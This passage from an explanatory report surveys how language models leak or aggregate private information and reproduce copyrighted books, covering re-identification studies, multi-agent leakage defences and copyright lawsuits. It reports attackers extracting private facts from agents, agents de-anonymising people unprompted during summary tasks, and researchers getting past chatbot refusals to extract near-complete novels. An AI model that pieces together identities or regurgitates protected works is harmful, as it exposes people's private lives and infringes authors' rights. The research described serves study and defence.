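Under plain reasoning, the attacker got the private fact from the Qwen agents in 68.9% of cases, the same rate at which they answered legitimate questions. The two rates were also equal for the Gemini agents, at 65.9%. Much of the blocking reported in the table for these two models was therefore probably ordinary failure, such as a missed step, rather than caution. GPT-5 did distinguish between the two kinds of question, which suggests that more capable models notice some risky combinations without help.

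The theory-of-mind defence blocks most attacks but also keeps some legitimate users from getting answers. Suppose 1,000 people question the Gemini agents and ten of them want a private fact. Compared with plain reasoning, the defence stops about six more of the ten, but about 129 more of the other 990 fail to get an answer. The consensus defence stops nearly as many attackers and answers slightly more legitimate questions than plain reasoning, though with 119 scenarios the four-point difference could be chance. On a stricter test, which required the agents to both block the private fact and answer the matching legitimate question, the best result was 61.8%.

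Both stronger defences relied on information that real systems often lack. Their instructions named the risky combination and allowed agents to share part of it but not all or most. At Halden, someone would have had to foresee that staff moves, past projects and a lease would together reveal a product. Naming the combination also did little by itself for the two weaker models. Without the attacker's earlier questions, Qwen agents blocked 35.8% of private facts, up from 31.1%, and Gemini agents did not improve. The consensus defence also needs the agents to share each questioner's history. A company can arrange that among its own agents, but not with a property register, a conference website and another firm's chatbot.

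### Why a limit on each agent is not a limit on the whole

Limiting how much each agent may reveal can fail to protect private information. For example, someone tosses a coin and tells one agent the result. They tell a second agent the same result if a certain patient has diabetes and the opposite result if not. Each agent knows only what looks like an ordinary coin toss, so neither can reveal anything about the patient on its own, however freely it answers. But anyone who asks both agents can compare their answers and learn for certain whether the patient has diabetes.

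Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents in a chain, where each passes its output to the next and outsiders see only the last output. They measured leakage as mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Let *S*₁ to *S*ₙ be the private data of *n* agents and *O*ₙ the final output. If the *i*th agent's output carries at most *ε*ᵢ of information about its own private data, the theorem states that

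*I*(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹*ε*₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²*ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ.

The right-hand side doubles the running total at each agent and then adds that agent's own allowance. If every agent has the same allowance *ε*, the guarantee for a chain of *n* agents is (2ⁿ − 1)*ε*, or 3*ε* for two agents and 31*ε* for five. More than half of the 31*ε* comes from the first agent, because every later step doubles its contribution. Asif and Amiri therefore recommend stricter limits early in the chain.

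The formula gives an upper limit, so a chain of five agents may leak far less than 31 times the allowance. In an experiment with a LLaMA model of 7 billion weights and medical exam questions, average mutual information roughly doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while the theoretical limit grows about tenfold. Over the same range, the share of private facts that the system protected fell from 42% to 21%. Training the agents to reduce the mutual information raised this share to 81% with two agents and 70% with five, but lowered performance on legitimate questions by about six percentage points. The theorem also assumes that the agents' private data are independent, which is seldom true of records about one patient or the staff of one firm.

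### Facts that the training data only implies

A model can also combine facts before anyone asks it a question, such as by inferring a student's university from where the student's professor works. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do this when the evidence is spread across thousands of documents. They wanted to know whether a model could still infer dangerous knowledge from hints left in the training data after a developer had removed the knowledge itself.

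In one well-known test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. No document named the city, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. Each distance narrows the location to a ring on the globe, and several rings cross at one point. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so it had probably worked out the location during training.

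The training data contained about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, far more than the few traces Halden's plan left on the web. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, particularly in smaller models, and leave open how much it matters in practice. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, so the ability may be stronger in more capable models.

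Later work extended the result from numbers to descriptions. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of invented chatbots, but not on any conversations with them. GPT-4o could then name a chatbot when shown its typical replies. The same skill applied to people would let a model recognise an unnamed writer from a description it had read elsewhere, although the experiment did not test that. Models can also infer a trait from examples of behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts work in which models trained only to make risky choices could report that they were risky.

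Some of these inferences are false. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that correct deductions and invented facts came from the same mechanism in five models. The models associate concepts that occur together in training, whether or not one causes the other. For example, a model might learn that several engineers who moved to Leeds worked on glucose sensors, and then attribute sensor work to another engineer who moved there for family reasons. No document would contain the error, so the engineer would have no publisher to ask for a correction.

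### Finding and combining facts on the web

A model with retrieval can openly join facts and narrow down candidates, using documents it has just found. Researchers have measured this mostly by removing names from a text and checking whether a model can restore them. The method goes back to two data releases. Netflix published film ratings under anonymous numbers, and Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) matched some of them to named reviews on IMDb. In 2006, AOL published users' search histories without names.

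In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix test with AI models that had no web access. They gave each model a few of one person's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and 1,000 anonymous records to search. With eight ratings, the older software found the right record at least 98% of the time and GPT-5 found it 99% of the time. With only two ratings, the older software found it 56% to 60% of the time and GPT-5 79%. Claude 4.5 found it only 53% of the time, often because it left several candidates unresolved. When the data is tidy and has plenty of overlap, models add little except the convenience of not having to write the software.

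For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and removed histories in which people had searched for their own names. An agent with web access proposed identities without a list of candidates, and the researchers could confirm ten of them from public evidence. One history contained searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and certain venues. Each detail fitted many people, but only one person in the public records matched them all. Identifying the person behind a history also linked them to its searches about health, legal trouble or money. The ten cases don't give a success rate for ordinary users, because the researchers picked the 40 histories for their detail.

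The same researchers tested whether models identify people without being asked to. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 test cases with a harmless-sounding task. A user could therefore ask for a summary of an anonymous record and receive a name.

Lermen and colleagues ran the largest tests on ordinary text. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and account handles from the material and gave an agent with web search a description of each person. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67% of the total (its recall). It named 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

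The researchers then ran three larger tests without web search, in which software had to match accounts within a fixed pool. In the two Reddit tests, they split each person's posts in half, either by discussion group or by date, and treated the halves as separate accounts. They compared the results with those of an adapted version of the Netflix method. The table gives the recall when 99% of the answers were correct.

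| Task | People to match | Pool | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Posts in different Reddit film groups | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier and later Reddit posts | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The older method compares fixed fields, such as ratings, and does badly when few fields overlap or the evidence is in free text. Language models can use a passing remark about a former employer or a child's school. They also compare the leading candidate with the person in detail, and without that comparison, recall in the LinkedIn test was only 4.4%.

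Lermen and colleagues grouped people by how many films they had discussed in both halves, and people with more films in common were easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. The size of the pool had a weaker effect. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2% as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives about 45%, which the researchers treat as a rough estimate.

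Most of these tests assume that the person has a matching account somewhere in the pool. In practice many people don't, and a search for them can only produce false matches. Let *π* be the share of people who have a match. Let TPR be the rate at which the system finds the right match when there is one, FMR the rate at which it picks a wrong match for such people, and FPIR the rate at which it names someone when there is no match at all. Then

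precision = *π* · TPR / (*π* · TPR + *π* · FMR + (1 − *π*) · FPIR).

Suppose a system names the right person 50% of the time and the wrong person 2% of the time when a match exists, and names someone 1% of the time when no match exists. If everyone has a match, its precision, the share of names that are correct, is 96%. If only one person in 100 has a match, precision falls to 33%. An attacker can raise it again by accepting only the answers in which the system is very confident, but this lowers recall, the share of people with a match who are correctly named. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall at 90% precision would still be about 9% if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

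The researchers conclude that people who post under pseudonyms are no longer protected by practical obscurity, the protection a fact has when finding it takes too much effort. Their evidence is stronger for talkative users with a public professional life than for cautious ones. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn care less about anonymity than most, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone keeps separate. The researchers acknowledge both limitations and argue that these inflate recall more than precision. The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training, but recall rose when they reasoned for longer, so memorization alone doesn't explain the results.

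*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) separated what models remember from what they find online. Wen and Li used public information about 822 people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit under their own names, and had a model write an interview with each person that left out the name. The five best set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people from these interviews. Without web search, three models still identified 15% to 28%. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, made about half of their correct identifications by guessing the name first and then using the web to confirm it. Without web search, they still got about 80% of these cases right, so taking a page offline would not have prevented most of these identifications.

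Removing names from the interviews was also not enough to prevent narrowing. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and similar details in 143 interviews whose subject at least one set-up had identified. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Ordinary wording, such as a job described together with a project and a period of years, left people identifiable. Mistakes also affect other people. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model settled on someone else, 81.6% of its answers named a specific wrong person. The overall figures apply to people with unusually public lives, and Wen and Li warn against reading them as the risk for the whole population.

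A stranger who already has a person's name doesn't need to re-identify them. The stranger can ask for everything about that person, and the model searches for the name and collects what it finds. For example, ChatGPT's research tool was already given the person's identity when it found the cat's name in a web page's code. Mireshghallah and Li see the model as acting like a search engine in such cases. They mention a more personal example, the former names of transgender people, which can remain on old pages.

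Mireshghallah and Li place aggregation among five kinds of privacy incident:

- A model reproduces personal information from its training data.
- A provider exposes users' chats, through a security breach or through consent that users did not understand.
- An agent passes on information from a user or a document to someone who should not have it.
- A model infers an attribute, such as the place where someone took a photograph.
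- A model collects scattered public details about one person.

They found that 92% of the privacy papers they counted dealt with the first two kinds. They attribute this to established research communities around techniques such as training models without gathering users' data on a central server. Such techniques can protect a private chat but not a fact already on the web. The other three kinds are most neglected in machine learning, where only 4.4% of the privacy papers at the main conferences dealt with them, compared with 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at conferences on language processing. In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also find that researchers have focused more on training data than on what people can do with a working model.

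In Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy*, Tianshi Li describes aggregation as potentially the most dangerous of the five, because it takes no technical skill. Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, has a search feature in which a model retrieves and summarises users' posts. In April 2025, people discovered that entering just someone's user ID could bring up personal details, and some suspected that the feature also drew on private posts. The ID links a person's posts because it appears beside all of them.

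## When does memorised text become a copyright problem?

Memorised text can become a copyright problem at three points. Suppose a newspaper publishes a long article about Halden's move to Leeds, and a developer copies it into a training dataset. Training may then store the article in the model's weights so completely that someone could extract it. The model may also write out several paragraphs of it for a user. The newspaper can object to each copy separately, and a court may allow one and forbid another.

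American developers defend copying works for training as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), a federal judge in California held that copying books to train language models was fair use. In Kadrey v. Meta (2025), another judge in the same district also found fair use but, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* notes, stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. A Delaware judge rejected the defence that year in Thomson Reuters' case against a competitor. Whether a model's weights or answers contain a copy depends on how much the model memorises.

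### How much of a book the weights can hold

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so researchers can calculate the probability the models give to any text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random, and the other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

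They cut each book into passages of 100 tokens. The model received the first 50 tokens of a passage, and the researchers calculated the probability *p* that it would continue with exactly the next 50, *t*₁ to *t*₅₀. This is the product of the model's probabilities for each token, given everything before it:

*p* = Pr(*t*₁ | opening) × Pr(*t*₂ | opening, *t*₁) × … × Pr(*t*₅₀ | opening, *t*₁, …, *t*₄₉).

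If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a user would need about 200 attempts on average to get the exact passage once.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because it requires an average probability of about 87% for each of 50 tokens in a row. They checked it on books that came out after the Llama models had finished training. In one such novel, every passage was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. High values of *p* are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

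The researchers moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book that lies in at least one passage above a chosen probability. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at *p* ≥ 1% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 10% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 50% |
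|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*, even the large Llama models had memorised less than 2% of the text. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised only 4% to 6% of *The Alchemist*, so a developer's training choices matter as well as a book's fame.

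An average doesn't show these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. If all 200,000 books were the same length, that could mean two pages of every 300-page book, or all of 1,200 books and none of the rest. Copyright owners sue over particular works, so the owners of those 1,200 books would have a strong case, but nobody would have much of a case if the model had memorised only two pages of each book.

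High coverage does not mean that a user could read the book, because they must supply the 50 tokens before each passage and so must already have half of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. It wrote a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

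### Books from commercial products

Commercial chatbots add safeguards against copying, and users cannot inspect their weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers note that the plaintiffs in Bartz and Kadrey had presented no compelling evidence that the models at issue could write out their books. They gave each of the four models the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got past their safeguards.

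The researchers measured success with near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, almost exact stretches. Software finds every exact match between the output and the book. It joins neighbouring matches with no more than two words between them and discards results shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining matches across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything with fewer than 100 matching words. Finally,

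nv-recall = matching words in the remaining stretches / words in the whole book.

For a book of 80,000 words, ten reproduced passages of 800 words each would score 8,000/80,000, or 10%. Fifty scattered sentences of 30 words would score zero, although a model is very unlikely to have written them by chance, so the score tends to understate copying. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

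| Model | nv-recall | Longest near-exact stretch | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that produced the most text, so they warn against using the results to rank the models. Even the 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. That figure is a minimum for what the model had memorised, because GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter, and a more intensive attempt that supplied more of the original text recovered more.

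*Harry Potter* is again an exception. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their 13 books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, yet most runs produced 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, which are in copyright in the United States, and of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are not. None of the four models could continue a novel from July 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude app by late November 2025. These results are therefore better evidence of what training can leave in a model's weights than of what people get from chatbots today.

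Some of the output copied a book's content but not its sentences. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new scenes with the novel's characters and events, and the output's nv-recall was zero. They saw such text from all four models but did not measure how much. This kind of copying most resembles a cast list or a family tree. In 2025, a New York judge let authors proceed with a claim about plot summaries.

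### What ordinary users receive

In lawsuits by news publishers and authors, OpenAI's lawyers rely on evidence from 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the company had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company's expert found 24 verbatim copies of text from the publishers' articles in them. That is 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and the longest copied passages had 29 and 43 words. In its brief against the authors, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 copies of text from their books in the same conversations. Twelve of these had 32 words or fewer, and the others had 67 and 122.

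OpenAI also reports how much text experts extracted when they tried to force the models to copy. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models unavailable to the public. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest continuous passage was 1,899 words, or 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones*.

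A forced test and a search of chat logs are evidence about different copies. If one determined person can get a text out of a model, the text is in the weights even if nobody else ever sees it, which matters for the claim that the model is itself a copy. Chat logs show how often the public receives copied text. That matters for claims about answers and for harm to the market, since a newspaper doesn't lose readers to an article the model never outputs. The 95.8% from Claude and the 0.00012% from ChatGPT measure different things, so both could be correct even if they described the same model.

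At OpenAI's rate of 24 in 20 million, a service with a billion conversations a week would write out about 1,200 passages from these publishers' articles alone. Judging by the sample, most would be a sentence or two. The rate also depends on the product. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs that ChatGPT had generated before the company introduced a filter against copied text. The rate in later conversations reflects the filter as well as the model.

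The results of the forced tests need the same caution as the Books3 average. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that The New York Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of that would be about 157,000 articles. An average of 4.4% per article could also include a few articles reproduced almost in full.

### A long work from short answers

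In the Claude experiment, the model wrote out about 76,000 words of *Harry Potter* across some 480 replies. The book has about 80,000 words, since GPT-4.1's 3,200 words were 4.0% of it. The average reply contained about 160 matching words, or 0.2% of the book, which is no longer than a quotation in a review, but the replies pasted together contain nearly the whole novel.

The outcome of a lawsuit could depend on whether a court judges each reply separately or adds up everything that one user collected. A court that judges them separately may find 480 trivial quotations, even though the replies together make up a pirated novel. OpenAI similarly measures passages one at a time when it argues that no copied passage in the chat logs exceeded 0.017% of an author's book.

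An American precedent supports adding up the fragments of a work that people can extract. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets of them in search results. The plaintiffs' experts had run many searches to collect as much text as they could, and the court considered the total, which was no more than 16% of a book in scattered fragments. The court focused on how much text the public could get as a substitute for the book, and held that the snippets were not an effective one.

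OpenAI compares the 16% with the average of under 4.4% that the publishers' experts obtained. This helps OpenAI for a typical article, but it compares an average with a maximum. A plaintiff could respond with the 76.8% of *Harry Potter* extracted from Gemini, most of which would be in long, readable passages in the right order. A plaintiff suing over *Sandman Slim* could not make that argument. Cooper and colleagues note another difference from the Google case, in which the court rejected the argument that hackers might steal the scanned books from Google's database. With some models, a user can recover parts of a book through ordinary prompts, without hacking anything.

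The question can arise even if nobody assembles the whole text. Cooper and colleagues imagine a million users each prompting a model with the opening of a memorised passage. If *p* is 0.1%, about 1,000 of them would receive the next 50 tokens exactly. Each would have only a sentence or two, but the service would have delivered the passage about 1,000 times. A court might therefore find a good deal of copying across the service as a whole, even though it would find very little in any one user's answer.

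A court must also decide who made the copy. Cooper and colleagues consider the case against a developer stronger when simple prompts produce the text. They think someone who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy, such as a plaintiff's lawyer, should bear some of the responsibility. They also doubt that many people will use models this way, because there are easier ways to pirate a book. That weakens a claim of lost sales, but the weights could still contain a copy.

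### Is the model itself a copy?

In November 2025, two European courts gave opposite answers about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that licenses music for German composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the law firm CMS, GEMA sought damages, information and an order against further use.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court found that training had fixed song lyrics in the model's weights, which made the model a reproduction under EU law. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. ChatGPT reproduced them in reply to simple questions, such as what the refrain of a song was, and the court reasoned that they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify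 the specific data inside the model that held the lyrics, but the court disagreed because users could retrieve the lyrics.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in section 44b of the German Copyright Act for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court refused to apply the exception to memorisation or to the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges considered this so clear that they did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, even though that court was already considering a related Hungarian case. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

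In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom, and it also dropped its claim about the images that users generated. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had unlawfully imported it. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it had never stored Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

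The Munich and London rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had seen ChatGPT output whole lyrics and had to decide whether text that can be retrieved from a model counts as stored in it. The London judge had no such evidence about Getty's photographs and applied a different statute. An English court might still find that a model contains a copy of a book if the model wrote out the book from its first few words.

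Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model contains a copy of whatever it has memorised. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. A disc of music files qualifies because a machine can play the songs. On their view, a model's weights also qualify, even if the memorised text is hard to extract. If a model writes out a long, unusual text that was not in the prompt, the text must have come from the weights.

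Small adjustments to a model's weights can add up to a memorised book, as the near-exact *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B shows. In its brief against the authors, OpenAI maintains that training stores no particular excerpt and only makes millions of these adjustments. That is a fair description of training, but it does not rule out memorisation, and OpenAI itself accepts that a model can memorise passages that recur often in its training data.

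A stronger objection to treating a model as a copy is the consequences. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *Harry Potter*, then every download of the model distributes the book. Cooper and colleagues suppose a million downloads, which they call conservative. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed and can order the destruction of infringing copies. A company that keeps its weights private would face less risk than Meta, even if its model had memorised the same books. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that difference. They also oppose a blanket exemption for published models, because developers can reduce memorisation, for example by removing duplicate texts from the training data.

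Even if a model is found to be a copy, that copy might be fair use and so not infringe. Cooper and colleagues think the fair use argument is strong for a company that keeps its model private and lets it produce only new text. They think it is weaker if the company sells or releases the model, because the memorised books are then part of the product.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will choose a narrower rule, a functional test under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can easily extract that work from it. They reason that weights hold statistical relationships that may or may not lead to the original text, and that neither the statute nor earlier cases deal with such an object. American courts have so far rejected only a broader claim, that a model is an infringing derivative of everything its developer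 trained it on. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, including Kadrey and Bartz. He and Cooper nevertheless call the functional test unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law.

Under the functional test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The test also fits both European results, since ChatGPT easily reproduced the lyrics and nobody had shown that Stable Diffusion would do the same with Getty's photographs. Its main attraction is that it reflects the harm to authors, who lose little from text that nobody can extract.

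But someone has to decide what "easily" means. The share of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised was 91% if one success in 100 attempts is easy enough, and 43% if it must be one in two. The answer also depends on prompt length. Cooper and colleagues found coverage of about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A model could also become a copy years after release, with no change to its weights, because someone had found a better prompt. And the same weights might count as a copy when a company publishes them but not when it keeps them behind a filter.

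Either approach requires a decision about each work in each model. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of all, suit claims about memorisation poorly. Memorisation varied widely even between books by the same author, such as Ta-Nehisi Coates. An author whose book a model has barely memorised cannot rely on the evidence about *Harry Potter*.

### The New York Times case

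The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now hearing the case together with those of the Daily News group of newspapers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers filed for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on questions where the important facts are not in dispute. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warned that a win for The Times could upset the AI industry's business models, while a win for OpenAI could weaken publishers' control over their content.

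PPC Land reports that the publishers allege copying at five stages: acquiring the articles, training on them, retrieving them to support an answer, writing out their text, and a fifth stage that is blacked out in the public version of the brief. For now, the publishers seek judgment on retrieval and answers only against Microsoft. They say the claims against OpenAI must wait until the judge decides whether to penalise the company. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reported that the publishers had accused OpenAI of withholding evidence.

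The publishers also had to define a match. For The Times and the Daily News group, the publishers seek judgment only on articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A jury would consider the rest. This rule is far looser than nv-recall's 100-word minimum because it is meant to identify articles that the defendants copied, whether or not any model memorised them.

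The two sides answered each other's motions on October 23. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that chatbots serve the same purpose as their articles, delivering news, and that the defendants copied the articles whole. They also argue that the defendants must prove there was no market harm. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI replies that training transforms the articles into something new, and that the publishers confuse training with its separate web-browsing feature. It also points out that The Times's revenue is growing and that two thirds of the articles date from before 1981.

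The US government has filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a middle position from the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The Foundation considers training likely to be fair use, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. If the judge agreed, OpenAI's risk would come mainly from documents ChatGPT retrieves, and much less from what its models have memorised.

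In August, the judge dismissed some of the claims by The Times and Ziff Davis. In October, the plaintiffs withdrew a study after OpenAI objected that their lawyers had not disclosed that they funded it. In late November, OpenAI's own timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, still listed no ruling on the September motions, and the case entered December 2026 undecided. Even a ruling on training would leave the publishers' claims about the answers OpenAI's models give to be decided later.

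## Can a set of facts be protected when no single fact is?

The law sometimes protects a set of facts because of how it was made or kept, rather than because of the facts themselves. Copyright covers an original choice or order of facts, as well as the "facts" that a novelist invents. In the European Union, publishers have a separate right in press articles, and database makers have a right that protects their investment. Trade-secret law can cover a confidential collection even if each item in it is public. A list of true, public facts that a user rebuilds from a model's answers usually falls outside all of these protections. The exceptions depend mostly on whose collection the facts came from and how someone extracted them.

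### Telephone listings and original choices

The American rule comes from Feist v. Rural (1991), a dispute over telephone listings. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers. It refused to license the listings to Feist, which published a directory for a much wider area, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's white pages, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had made up to catch copiers.

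The Supreme Court ruled for Feist. Copyright requires originality, which means the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. People discover facts rather than create them, so nobody can hold copyright in a customer's telephone number. Someone who compiles facts can be original in selecting or arranging them, but copyright then covers only the selection and arrangement. Rural had listed every customer by surname, with town and number, and the Court saw nothing creative in that. Rural's work in gathering the listings did not entitle it to copyright either, because the Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had rewarded such effort.

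A staff directory for Halden would get no more copyright protection than Rural's. If Halden's website lists its 40 employees alphabetically with their job titles, a competitor in the United States may copy every name and title. Someone who asks a model about each employee takes even less, because they never see the page and they order the answers themselves. The recursive extraction behind GPTKB also breaks its sources into triples, which discards their arrangement.

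Even a large overlap with an original selection may be lawful. In Key Publications v. Chinatown Today (1991), the publisher of a directory for New York's Chinese-American community had left out businesses she expected to close soon, and a federal appeals court accepted that choice as original. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 listings in a rival directory also appeared in hers, which had about 9,000. The court found no infringement because the directories differed in selection and in arrangement. Hers had about 260 categories, and the rival's had 28.

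A user can ask a model for the selection itself. Suppose a trade magazine publishes a list of 30 sensor engineers to watch. Telling a user where one of them works gives only a fact, but a complete answer to "Who was on the magazine's list?" would reproduce the editors' choice of engineers, which is the one part of the list that copyright covers.

Some entries are themselves judgments. In CCC v. Maclean Hunter (1994), the same appeals court protected a guide to used-car prices because its editors had estimated the values rather than simply found them. By that reasoning, a model that reproduces an analyst's estimated values for 200 private firms could be copying protected material, even though each answer is a single number.

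### Short summaries of free documents

In September 2026, a ruling extended American copyright to very short summaries of court opinions, although anyone may copy the opinions themselves. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write these summaries, called headnotes, to state the points of law in an opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a competing search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions.

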